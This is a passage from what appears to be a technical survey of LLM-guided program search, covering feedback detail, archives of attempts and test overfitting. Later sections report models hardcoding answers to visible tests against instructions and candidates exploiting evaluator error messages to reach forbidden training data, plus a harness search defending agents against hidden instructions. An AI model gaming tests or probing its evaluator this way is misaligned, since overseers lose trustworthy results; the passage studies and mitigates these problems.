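| Without the preference for simple changes | 53.8% |
| Without the stages | 51.3% |

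Removing the failed examples had the smallest effect, possibly because the model could still see the correct inputs and outputs and work out where a candidate went wrong. The difference is also small for this benchmark, whose average gives equal weight to four groups of tasks. One group appears to have only 18 tasks, judging by its percentages, so three more failures there would lower the average by about four points.

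### Repair without a correct diagnosis

A proposer may not need to find the cause of a failure. It can make a plausible change, run the tests, and keep the change if they pass. Programmers sometimes work this way, and an automated search can try many more changes than a person can.

Some evidence suggests that models can repair a failed run by choosing a step to change. Wang and colleagues had their model choose and change a step in each of 298 failed coding runs, and the agent then continued from that step. This fixed 50.3% of the runs, and allowing up to five changes raised the figure to 67.1%. These rates are much higher than the model's accuracy at naming a labelled step in natural failures. A change in the wrong place can still help if it lets the agent undo an earlier mistake. Some of the runs might also have succeeded on another attempt without any change.

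*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result, in which fixes based on a method's diagnoses raised task success by 22.4% on average, even though the method misidentified most of the decisive steps. It notes that the original report is unclear about whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

Changing a harness is harder than rescuing one run, because the change has to work on many tasks. In a study by Wang and colleagues, proposers could try a new harness on a few training tasks before submitting it. Only 17 of 170 trials fixed a failing task that the change targeted. Over 18 searches, the submitted changes fixed 148 tasks in a separate validation set and broke 134.

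If each trial had an independent 10% chance of success, a proposer would need seven trials for a slightly better than even chance of at least one fix. Each trial runs a coding agent on up to three tasks, so guessing takes a lot of compute.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared diagnosis and testing directly. They added both to Agentic Harness Engineering, the system that had brought little improvement on TerminalBench-2, and then removed one or the other. The table shows the share of new programming tasks that the resulting harnesses solved.

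| Additions to the system | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis reports and trial runs | 38.0% |
| Diagnosis reports without trial runs | 37.7% |
| Trial runs without diagnosis reports | 35.8% |
| Neither | 34.0% |

Without the added reports, the proposer used more than three times as many trial runs and still produced a weaker harness. This is evidence against relying on guesswork, but each result comes from a single search, and the differences are only one or two times the measurement error. With smaller models, removing either addition lowered the score by about two points.

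A second experiment shows the risk of trusting a diagnosis without testing it. The proposer was a version of Meta-Harness that could also rewrite its own instructions and tools between rounds. It was used in two searches, only one of which allowed trial runs. Both proposers read the same kind of traces and found similar causes of failure in the first round, including runs that ended without any changes to the code.

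The proposer without trial runs wrote a component to rescue runs that stopped early, but the component was faulty and caused errors in 40 of the next round's 110 training runs. None of that proposer's later harnesses beat the starting one on the validation tasks. The proposer with trial runs ended with a harness that solved 41.1% of new tasks, compared with 34.0% for the starting harness. When the proposer couldn't rewrite its own instructions, trial runs made almost no difference, with 39.8% of tasks solved compared with 39.2%.

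Guessing and testing also depends on tests that distinguish a real repair from one that passes by luck. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, 42 runs ended with a program that failed the hidden tests, and 36 of those programs had passed every example available to the search.

The median function has the same weakness. A proposer that relied only on 2.5 being the average of 1 and 4 might change the last line to average the first and last elements. That version passes all six tests, because an array of length 2 has only a first and a last element. On the array 1, 2, 3, 10, it returns 5.5 instead of the correct median, 2.5.

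## Archives of earlier attempts

An archive lets the proposer compare attempts, which feedback on a single candidate doesn't. If two attempts differ in one known way, their results show the effect of that change, even if the proposer can't follow a trace. But an edit often changes several things at once, so the comparison may not show which change mattered.

### Two changes at once

Suppose the proposer lowers every index by one in both return lines of the faulty median function, on the assumption that the function reads one position too far. This repairs the line for even lengths but breaks the line for odd lengths, where `a[n/2]` was correct. The new candidate passes the two tests with even lengths and fails the other four, so its score falls from 4 to 2.

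From these two scores alone, the proposer can't tell which change did the harm. The two changes are confounded, meaning that their effects are mixed together in one result. A proposer that trusts the score would discard both changes, including the correct repair. A third candidate with only one of them settles the question:

| Candidate | Odd-length line | Even-length line | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
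| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 of 6 |
| Second | Indices lowered | Indices lowered | 2 of 6 |
| Third | Unchanged | Indices lowered | 6 of 6 |

Per-test results would have given the same answer without a third candidate, because each line affects different tests. They would be less useful if the score were a running time, because every part of the program contributes to it.

Testing one change at a time can miss repairs that require two changes together. In the line for even lengths, lowering either of the two wrong indices alone leaves the score at 4. An archive of single changes would therefore list both as useless, although together they repair the function.

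### What archives keep

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve chooses which programs to keep. Each island sorts its programs into a grid by their characteristics. A new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. The prompt contains the parent and three to five other programs, chosen for high scores or variety. In one search of 1,500 rounds, only about 12% of the proposals entered the archive, so later prompts showed little of what had failed.

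Other systems store written lessons as well as programs. *EvoMem* (2026) describes one that turns the successful edits from a finished search into short records for later searches. These records made some, but not all, later searches faster or better.

Agents can also manage the archive themselves, as Meta-Harness's proposer does with its folders. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared store of past attempts, notes and reusable tools, and let them choose what to read and write. On a task to speed up a low-level program, one agent cut the running time to 1,350 processor cycles after 56 evaluations. OpenEvolve, using the same model, reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations. The CORAL agent could also run its own tests between evaluations, so the archive may not explain the difference.

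### AdaEvolve: islands and written tactics

*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that combines islands with written advice. The islands are arranged in a ring, and at fixed intervals each sends its best programs to the next. AdaEvolve also tracks how much each island has recently improved. If a new candidate beats the island's best score by a fraction *δ*, or by nothing (*δ* = 0), the system updates a signal *G*:

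$$G_t = \rho\,G_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\delta_t^2$$

where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old improvements fade. When an island's *G* is low, the search more often picks parents there at random instead of by score. When *G* is low on every island, the system adds a new one. A separate rule gives more rounds to islands that have recently made large gains relative to the best score overall.

If all the islands stall, AdaEvolve sends a language model the task, the evaluator's code and recent failed attempts. The model diagnoses why the current approach has stopped improving and suggests a new tactic. Later prompts include this tactic as an instruction to the proposer. In one circle-packing search, the score had stayed at 2.541 for eight rounds. The model suggested adjusting the circles' positions with a numerical optimiser, and the next round reached 2.610.

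The developers removed or replaced one feature at a time on two tasks. The signal processing task is to write a filter that removes noise from a changing signal. Higher scores are better, and each score is the average of three runs.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Fixed chance of picking parents at random | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Islands take equal turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
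| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No written tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the tactics hurt performance the most on both tasks, which suggests that failed attempts can be useful once a model has turned them into advice. But the model that writes the advice also sees the evaluator's code, so some of the benefit may come from that code. The full system's 0.718 may also be too high, since it is the best of three runs in the main results, which averaged 0.698. The loss from removing the tactics would still be large if measured from 0.698.

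AdaEvolve's test of a fixed exploration rate is hard to interpret. AdaEvolve normally picks parents at random with probability 0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √*G*), ignoring a tiny constant. This gives 70% for a stalled island and still about 65% for one whose best score rises by 10% every round. The fixed version used 30%, so it may have done worse because it explored less rather than because it couldn't adapt.

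### A log of edits and their effects

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues extended AdaEvolve with their automatic log of edits, which they call component-aware feedback. They did not change how AdaEvolve controls the search.

The system splits each program into named components, which are its functions and its top-level constants. Let *p*[*n*] be the code of component *n* in the parent and *p*′[*n*] its code in the child. After each evaluation, the system records

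$$C = \{\,n : p[n] \neq p'[n]\,\}, \qquad \Delta = \mu(p') - \mu(p)$$

where *μ* is the list of all the measures that the evaluator returns. *C* names every component that the edit added, removed or altered, and *Δ* gives the change in each measure. Ordinary code computes both, so no language model has to describe the edit. Each island keeps its own log, and islands merge their logs when they exchange programs.

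The proposer's prompt includes the ten most recent entries. When the search stalls, the system also compares programs with the seed program that the search started from, and shows these comparisons to the model that suggests new tactics. An edit to a strong parent may produce a program that is worse than the parent but still far better than the seed, in which case the general direction may be worth pursuing.

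Lin and colleagues tested the log on programs that search a collection of documents. Each program retrieves documents by matching words, then has a language model rank them. The evaluator scores the top ten results from 0 to 1. It also reports a ceiling, which is the score a perfect ranking of the retrieved documents would get, and the share of that ceiling the program achieved.

One log entry shows how the extra measures help. The proposer had removed one constant, changed two others and rewritten the main function, and the score fell:

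| | Ceiling | Share achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.481 | 0.796 | 0.383 |
| Child | 0.400 | 0.712 | 0.285 |

The score is the ceiling multiplied by the share. The ceiling depends only on which documents the program retrieves, and one of the changes had cut their number from 100 to 50, which probably lowered the ceiling. The log doesn't show which of the other changes lowered the share, because it links the result to the whole set *C*. Changes made together can therefore still be confounded.

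### Results of component-aware feedback

Lin and colleagues ran AdaEvolve with and without their additions on twelve datasets, three times each for 100 rounds. A fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the programs and also ranked documents within them. On queries not used in the search, the final programs averaged 0.346 with component-aware feedback and 0.323 without it, compared with 0.257 for the seed program.

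Component-aware feedback led on nine datasets and lost on three:

| Dataset | AdaEvolve | With component-aware feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.540 | 0.533 |
| Pony, a little-used programming language | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.119 | 0.087 |

On competition mathematics, both searches ended below the seed program's score of 0.130. Nearly two thirds of the average gain came from two datasets about mathematical theorems. On the one with the largest gain, the two methods' best runs scored almost the same (0.496 and 0.494), so component-aware feedback helped mainly by preventing poor runs.

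On ten datasets, the search with component-aware feedback reached AdaEvolve's final score on the search queries after a median of 31 rounds. Both searches typically improved by less than 1% in the last quarter of the rounds, so AdaEvolve must also have come close to its final score well before round 100. The median of 31 rounds therefore doesn't mean that the search with component-aware feedback was three times as fast.

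The better programs also used more tokens per query (71,800 compared with 53,700), which the score did not penalize. When Lin and colleagues used a score that also rewarded low token use, component-aware feedback gave slightly better rankings (0.305 compared with 0.296) with 11% fewer tokens.

Component-aware feedback shows the proposer more measures and also links them to particular components. An ablation on three datasets separated the two:

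| Version | Score on search queries | Score on held-out queries |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.416 | 0.358 |
| With more measures | 0.448 | 0.382 |
| With more measures linked to components | 0.454 | 0.403 |

Each addition contributed about half of the gain on held-out queries, but showing more measures produced almost all of the gain on the queries that the search was trying to improve. On the biology dataset, the version without the links scored higher on held-out queries, at 0.635 compared with 0.613. With three datasets and three runs each, these results are only weak evidence that knowing which component changed helps the proposer.

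The log made almost no difference on circle packing, which has only one measure. AdaEvolve averaged 2.619 without it and 2.617 with it. On the signal-processing task, where removing more noise makes the filter slower to follow real changes, the average rose from 0.651 without the log to 0.698 with it. Most of that gain may be due to one poor run without the log, which scored 0.521.

### Letting the model write the log

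In *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026), the language model writes the log itself. With each edit, it describes what it is changing and why it expects the change to help. Later prompts include the parent program's full code, but for other earlier programs they show only these descriptions and whether the score improved. On five tasks, DeltaEvolve used about 37% fewer tokens than a version of AlphaEvolve built on OpenEvolve, and its best program was better on every task.

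The model writes its reasons for an edit before the candidate runs, so they are predictions rather than diagnoses. If the edit works for a different reason, the log will pair a correct result with a wrong explanation.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how the AlphaEvolve version used its scores. Removing the scores from the prompt made little difference. On a hexagon-packing task, for example, the result was 0.972 with scores and 0.970 without them. When the system kept the scores in the prompt but chose earlier programs at random, the result fell to 0.786. The scores seem to have helped mostly by determining which programs the proposer received.

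This appears to conflict with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that a search with randomly chosen examples often did as well as an evolutionary one. But their random choice left out programs with errors, which probably excluded many of the worst examples.

### Removing the record of failures

Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad (2026), in *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis*, measured the value of failed attempts more directly. Their system, MEMOIR, writes programs for problems such as scheduling crews and loading containers. It develops one design through up to five versions, keeping a record of how each version did. From that record, it writes a short summary of the design, what went wrong and what to avoid, and uses the summary to propose the next design.

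Each search could evaluate only 16 programs. The table shows averages over seven problems, with scores relative to the best known solutions.

| Version | Score | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| No summaries of earlier designs | 66.2% | 91.4% |
| No failed programs in the record | 64.6% | 89.9% |
| No record of earlier versions of the design | 60.9% | 80.2% |

Leaving out the failed programs and their diagnoses lowered the score on six of the seven problems, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The evidence for the summaries is weaker because about three quarters of their effect came from one vehicle-routing problem, which appears to have only five test cases, judging by its percentages.

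Haji and colleagues also tried putting MEMOIR's detailed records and summaries into one shared memory, and the score fell by 8.5 points, about as much as when they removed the failures. Once MEMOIR has a valid program, it makes only one focused change at a time, so that the cause is easier to find if the score falls. This rule could miss repairs that need several changes together, as with the two wrong indices in the median function.

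An archive also lets a search return to earlier versions. *MemPro* (2026) describes a search for programs that manage an agent's memory of long conversations. Performance clearly dropped when the search could build only on the latest version, rather than on any earlier one.

### Long histories and repeated ideas

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) observed in *PACEvolve* that in longer searches the history fills up with failed attempts, because successes are rare, and the model then keeps proposing variations on those failures. This repetition may partly explain the recurring lines in Pelleriti and colleagues' recordings of evolutionary runs.

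PACEvolve keeps general ideas separate from the experiments that test them. It condenses the results for each idea and drops the least promising ideas when the list gets too long. It also keeps a permanent list of rejected ideas, so the search doesn't try them again.

Yan and colleagues compared this organised archive with simply adding a summary of every attempt to the prompt. They tested each version on finding the equation for an oscillator's motion, with ten runs of 1,000 rounds. The organised archive improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs stayed stuck. They explain that pruning removes weak ideas but keeps the best idea so far, even if it leads to a dead end. Returning the search to an earlier point and clearing the later history got rid of the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse.

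These results are consistent with MEMOIR's. PACEvolve also keeps a condensed record of its failures, and it has to manage a history of up to 1,000 attempts, compared with 16 in MEMOIR.

### The price of a longer prompt

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of rounds or evaluations, without counting the tokens used to read the archive. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 programming contest problems that have no known exact solution.

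The archive-based method is a custom adaptation of ShinkaEvolve. In independent refinement, each attempt starts from the problem description and revises its program up to five times. The prompt contains at most two programs, the best and the latest from that attempt, with their test results. FlashEvolve works similarly, but it usually starts new attempts from the best program so far and carries short notes between attempts.

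| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |

Archived programs other than the parent made up 46% of ShinkaEvolve's prompts for new candidates, so it could test fewer programs within its token budget. But this doesn't explain the whole gap between ShinkaEvolve and FlashEvolve. In another experiment, ShinkaEvolve had twice as many tokens as FlashEvolve and tested more programs, but still scored 108 points lower.

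These results seriously challenge archives that mainly show the proposer more programs. They don't cover a compact log like Lin and colleagues' or a search with a much larger budget. Independent refinement also keeps a small archive, since each prompt can include two earlier programs.

The test results in the prompt did help with repairs. When Xu and colleagues reduced them to a total score and the number of valid test cases, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next turn, down from 52%. Final scores also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

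### Wrong lessons and bad starting points

A mistaken lesson can affect every later attempt. Haji and colleagues acknowledge that if MEMOIR misdescribes why a design failed, its advice could rule out a family of useful methods. They base MEMOIR's summaries on results from running the programs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Accurate notes don't necessarily help either. Xu and colleagues could check 1,725 numerical claims in FlashEvolve's notes, and 94% of them matched earlier test results. The proposer carried out only 39% to 54% of the notes' recommendations in the next attempt, and removing the notes didn't lower the score. The best program and its test results may already have contained most of what the proposer needed.

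Stored programs can also mislead a search. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In all nine, the first program it kept as its best had failed every public test. Later programs that also failed every test tied with the first but did not replace it, so FlashEvolve kept building on the first program. Each of these attempts ended after two revisions without improvement. Sequential refinement, which keeps revising one program without such a limit, produced valid programs 46% of the time on the same problem.

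## When more feedback misleads the search or leaks the test

Accurate feedback can hurt a search, just as wrong notes and bad starting programs can. A detailed report may lead the proposer to focus on a few cases and neglect the rest, or give it enough information to write a program that works only on the tests. Error messages can also reveal where the evaluator keeps its files. Some evaluators therefore deliberately return less feedback than they could.

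### How much detail to return

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve to look for better algorithms for ten problems in computer systems. In one problem, the program has to schedule computing jobs as cheaply as possible without missing a deadline. It can rent spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but may become unavailable at any time.

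On this problem, the researchers compared three levels of feedback:

| Feedback | What the evaluator returned | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The overall cost | 7.7% |
| Moderate | Results for the five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed | Several measures for every scenario | 10.2% |

Both kinds of diagnostic feedback did better than the overall cost alone, so the experiment doesn't support going back to only reporting the cost. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting, meaning the program fit the scenarios in the feedback too closely. These percentages can't confirm this, because overfitting would appear as a gap between performance on those scenarios and on new ones. The full report may instead have made the worst cases harder to pick out. The comparison also covers only one problem.

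Cheng and colleagues credit feedback on individual cases for GEPA's success on four problems whose evaluators test many cases. GEPA had the best average on all four when GPT-5 wrote the programs, but with Gemini 3 it led on only one and tied for the lead on another. The three systems also differ in how they choose parents and build prompts, so the feedback may not explain even the GPT-5 results.

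The evidence on failed candidates favours keeping more information. FunSearch discards programs that crash, but Cheng and colleagues added a step to OpenEvolve that tries to repair them. In a search for ways to order database transactions, repairing one syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. In another search, a candidate exceeded the 600-second time limit, but the repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. These two successes show that a failed candidate can contain a good idea with a small fault, but not how often such repairs are worth the effort.

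### Advice that narrows the search

A hint about which method to use can narrow a search more than a report on what went wrong. On the transaction problem, hints about grouping transactions into batches led OpenEvolve towards worse designs. Without those hints, it found a policy that was 30% faster.

Hints were more useful once a search had stalled. A search for ways to balance work across graphics processors stopped improving after 12 rounds. The researchers then suggested allocating resources in proportion to demand, and the score rose by 28%. On Cloudcast, a problem about copying data cheaply between cloud regions, a hint about sharing routes raised a stalled score by 48%, while a search without the hint made no further progress. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding hints only after a search stalls. But the researchers chose these hints themselves, so the gains don't show that a search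 could produce equally good hints on its own.

ShinkaEvolve has a language model summarise recent programs every ten rounds and recommend what to try next. On a problem about placing language models on shared processors, the summarising model correctly reported that small local changes had stopped helping and suggested a binary search instead. On Cloudcast, it recommended reusing network links to save money. The recommendation didn't account for simultaneous transfers on one link slowing each other down, and the scores fell.

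Noisy scores make such advice riskier. In a simulation of network traffic, the same program could get different scores because transfers started at random times. ShinkaEvolve's summaries could then turn a lucky result into a recommendation for every later round. Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the median of several evaluations and waiting longer before summarising.

### How scores wear out a test set

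A search can overfit to its tests even if the evaluator returns only scores. Keeping the best of many candidates favors those that score well on these particular tests by chance, and such chance gains can accumulate when the search uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate. This is called adaptive overfitting.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with machine-learning competitions, in which participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows how accurate each submission is. Suppose every label is 0 or 1. A participant who knows nothing about the problem submits many random lists of zeros and ones, keeps those that are more than 50% accurate, and combines them by majority vote.

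Each chosen list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined list would score about 61% on the leaderboard. On any other labels, it would still be right only 50% of the time. In general, the false gain grows with the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden labels.

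More detailed feedback would reveal the labels faster. If the leaderboard marked every prediction right or wrong, a single submission would be enough to work out all the labels. The same kind of feedback lets a learner quickly find the hidden string of zeros and ones in the analysis by Xu, Nie and colleagues. Finding the string is the goal there, but the leaderboard's labels are only a sample for testing a general method, so finding them quickly makes the test useless.

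### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reports very little. Let *R* be the lowest error it has reported so far, and let *L* be the error of a new submission. The Ladder announces a new result only if

$$L < R - \eta$$

where *η* is a fixed step size. It then rounds *L* to the nearest multiple of *η* and reports that as the new *R*. Otherwise it repeats the old *R*.

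If the step *η* is 0.01 and the current best error is 0.20, submissions with errors of 0.194 and 0.50 both get the reply 0.20, and one with an error of 0.183 gets the reply 0.18. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, and each new result must be at least a step lower, the leaderboard can show only about 1/*η* improvements in total.

A complete record of the replies to *t* submissions therefore needs at most

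$$B = \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}$$

bits. An exact score on 4,000 labels can carry about 12 bits. The table compares the two for a step of 0.01.

| Submissions | Exact scores, at most | Ladder, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 bits | 1,900 bits |
| 10,000 | 120,000 bits | 2,240 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,200,000 bits | 2,580 bits |

The number of bits matters because it limits how many different candidates the feedback could have led to, which is at most 2<sup>*B*</sup>. For one candidate chosen in advance, the chance that its error on *n* test examples differs from its true error by more than *ε* is at most 2e<sup>−2*ε*²*n*</sup>. Adding up this chance over all the possible candidates gives

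$$2^{B+1}e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To keep this figure small, *n* has to grow in proportion to *B*, so a search that receives ten times as many bits about its test set needs about ten times as many test examples for the same guarantee. The extra bits that make richer feedback more attractive than a pass/fail verdict therefore also weaken the guarantee from a test set of fixed size.

The guarantee covers the worst case, though. The formula counts bits that reveal something true about the problem, which do no harm, in the same way as bits that reveal quirks of the test. Restricting feedback also makes the search harder. The Ladder protects the test by giving the same reply to every submission that falls short of the next step, so the replies can't guide the search among those submissions.

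Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, using 1,785 submissions from a real competition in predicting photo quality. It changed the ranking of the top ten only slightly, but there had been little overfitting under the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that participants who use a leaderboard only to check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder in effect.

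*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the Ladder's protection weakens when one participant has many accounts. The number of test examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Islands that each receive their own best score and then exchange programs would presumably cause a similar problem.

Automated searches may overfit more than those competitors did. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32. It had results from six models and could revise its method after each validation score. Over 34 candidates, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The evaluator returned only one number per candidate, but the agent already had the six models' results, so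 limiting the evaluator's feedback could not have hidden that information.

### Programs written for the visible tests

With ordinary programs, overfitting can be as simple as copying an answer. If the feedback on the faulty median function includes the array 1, 2, 3, 4 and the expected result 2.5, the proposer can add a line that returns 2.5 for that array. A score of 4 out of 6 doesn't give the proposer enough information to write this line.

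*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models adapted their code to visible tests even when their instructions forbade it. In one case, a model wrote a correct program after seeing some of the tests. After seeing all of them, it copied a data structure from a test into its program, which then failed.

One possible solution is to withhold the tests, as Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) did in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o fix issues in Python projects. Because a new issue usually comes without a test, a model first wrote one from the issue's description. If the fix failed this test, the system revised the code or the test up to 15 times. The researchers then checked the result against the developers' hidden tests and the project's older tests.

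The table shows how many of the revised fixes that passed the model's own test were still wrong:

| Feedback during revision | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and extra information about the failure | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Extra information without the test | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Reducing the feedback to pass or fail lowered the share of wrong fixes slightly for Claude and raised it for GPT-4o. It also reduced the number of correct fixes from eight to six for Claude and from nine to five for GPT-4o. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that restricting feedback solved the problem.

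The model's tests were part of the problem. In one issue, the web framework Django displayed stored data in the wrong format. The model's test contained one simple value, which the revised fix handled correctly. The fix failed the hidden tests because they included a value that the new format can't express. A fuller test would have detected this mistake and given the proposer useful feedback.

Ahmed and colleagues also let the system revise its code using the developers' real tests. Among the fixes that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else. When the models wrote the tests instead, 25.5% and 35.9% of the passing fixes were wrong. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because a fix that passes the real tests can be wrong only by failing the older tests.

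### Error messages that expose the evaluator

An agent can also get more information without learning more about the evaluator's tests. In *AgenticEvolve*, the agent on each island can run up to ten experiments before each formal evaluation. On two scheduling and packing tasks, the evaluator's test cases are hidden, but the task description explains how to generate similar ones, so the agent can measure a program's weaknesses on cases it generates itself.

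The developers compared this system with an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments. One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive. The table shows how far the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs.

| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
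| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

The improvement carried over to new test cases. In one run, the agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It designed a new packing rule based on this finding before submitting anything to the evaluator.

The experiments also reduced the need for formal evaluations. In five of six combinations of task and model, the agents needed at most 20 evaluations to match OpenEvolve's result after 180 rounds. But a run with experiments cost several times as much as one without, and the developers did not test whether the version without experiments would have caught up if it had spent the same amount on more evaluations.

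They also checked whether the evaluator's error messages leaked information. In 90 runs across the three systems, 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the error messages revealed the evaluator's location on the computer. They found no candidate that used that location. In two runs without experiments, however, the candidates used error messages to return extra results to the model. These results came from the candidates' own calculations and contained no hidden test data.

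An earlier run on a different task, discovering equations from data, had a more serious problem. Its candidates used an exposed location to obtain training data that this version of the system was not supposed to see, and the results spread to other islands. The developers replaced that run and shortened the messages. A failed evaluation now returns the type of error and where it occurred in the candidate, with an explanation only if the evaluator itself rejected the program. They also added a check that blocks suspicious candidates before they run.

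In the repeated runs, 14 submissions still tried to get extra information from the evaluation, and none succeeded. This is some evidence that the new restrictions work, though it doesn't separate the effect of the shorter messages from that of the check on candidates. The messages still contain the part most useful for locating faults, but the developers did not measure whether losing the rest made repairs harder. They also point out that the programs ran without a sandbox to enforce limits on file access, so the evaluation relied on an audit afterwards.

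### A reviewer that never sees the results

Instead of restricting what the proposer sees, *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets it read detailed records of failures but adds a reviewer that can't see them. The system searches for harnesses that protect an agent from harmful requests and from instructions hidden in the material it reads. Each harness contains written policies and code that can block an action.

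A search of this kind can learn shortcuts. For example, if an attack in the search set always uses a file with a particular name, a rule that blocks that name stops the attack in the search set but fails once someone renames the file. Repeating the evaluation on the same tasks doesn't reveal this weakness.

The reviewer is a language model that reads each new harness and a description of the application. It does not see the search tasks, earlier results or the proposer's reasoning. It looks for rules that would fail after a simple renaming or rewording and sends them back for revision before the harness is scored.

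Li and colleagues ran the search with and without this reviewer in three areas. The score is the share of ordinary tasks completed minus the share of attacks that succeeded, in percentage points.

| Area | Search score, with reviewer | Search score, without | Held-out score, with reviewer | Held-out score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecommunications | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
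| File systems | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Removing the reviewer left the search scores equal or higher but lowered the held-out scores by 19.5 points on average. An evaluator that returned only the search score would have given the worse harnesses higher scores in two of the three areas. But each result comes from a single search, so some differences may be due to chance.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap. In telecommunications, the search without a reviewer produced a privacy rule that applied only to tools with two particular names. In finance, an audit found no such rules in either harness, yet the held-out scores differed by 18.6 points.

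In the file-system search without a reviewer, the proposer identified that one of its rules depended on file names and wrote two later candidates that corrected this. But the search selected the older harness because its tie-breaking rule favoured candidates that used fewer tokens.

Li and colleagues also adapted Meta-Harness to a set of safety tasks, where its held-out score was 47.3, compared with 61.9 for their own system. They argue that a general search based on traces has no way to reject such shortcuts. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the reviewer because the systems also differ in other ways.

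### Hidden and separate tests

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some tests out of the search. They use one set for detailed feedback, a second to choose among the candidates, and a third to measure the winner once. If they keep using the third set to choose between searches, they gradually overfit to it too.

*AIRA_2* (2026) tested part of this approach with agents that do machine-learning research. Earlier agents often evaluated their own work, and their final test results could get worse as the search went on. *AIRA_2* fixed the evaluation data in advance and hid it from the agent. Results then kept improving over longer searches. After 72 hours, the selected solution was less than four percentile points below the best one found.

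Choosing the final solution on a separate, unseen set made little further difference, so *AIRA_2* attributes the earlier decline to noisy and changing evaluations rather than to overfitting. A consistent evaluator fixed those searches, and if this explanation is right, withholding detailed feedback would not have. The result may not carry over to smaller test sets, since six models were too few to prevent severe overfitting in *cua-speedrun*.

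More varied tests should also help, but the evidence in *Let the Barbarians In* is unclear. Its main text reports that a search limited to one pattern of spot-instance availability produced programs that did worse on new workloads. The appendix, however, reports similar cost curves and the same ranking of methods whether training used 3% of the available scenarios or all of them.

Held-out tests can't reveal a shortcut that also works on them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that exploited regularities in a dataset, such as the most frequent answer to its mathematics questions. The held-out questions had the same regularities, so those solutions also scored well on them.

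Cheng and colleagues searched for ways to balance work across processors, and one candidate achieved an excellent score by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to distribute. Probably no set of new workloads would have revealed this flaw. They fixed it by changing the evaluator to require at least one copy of every component.
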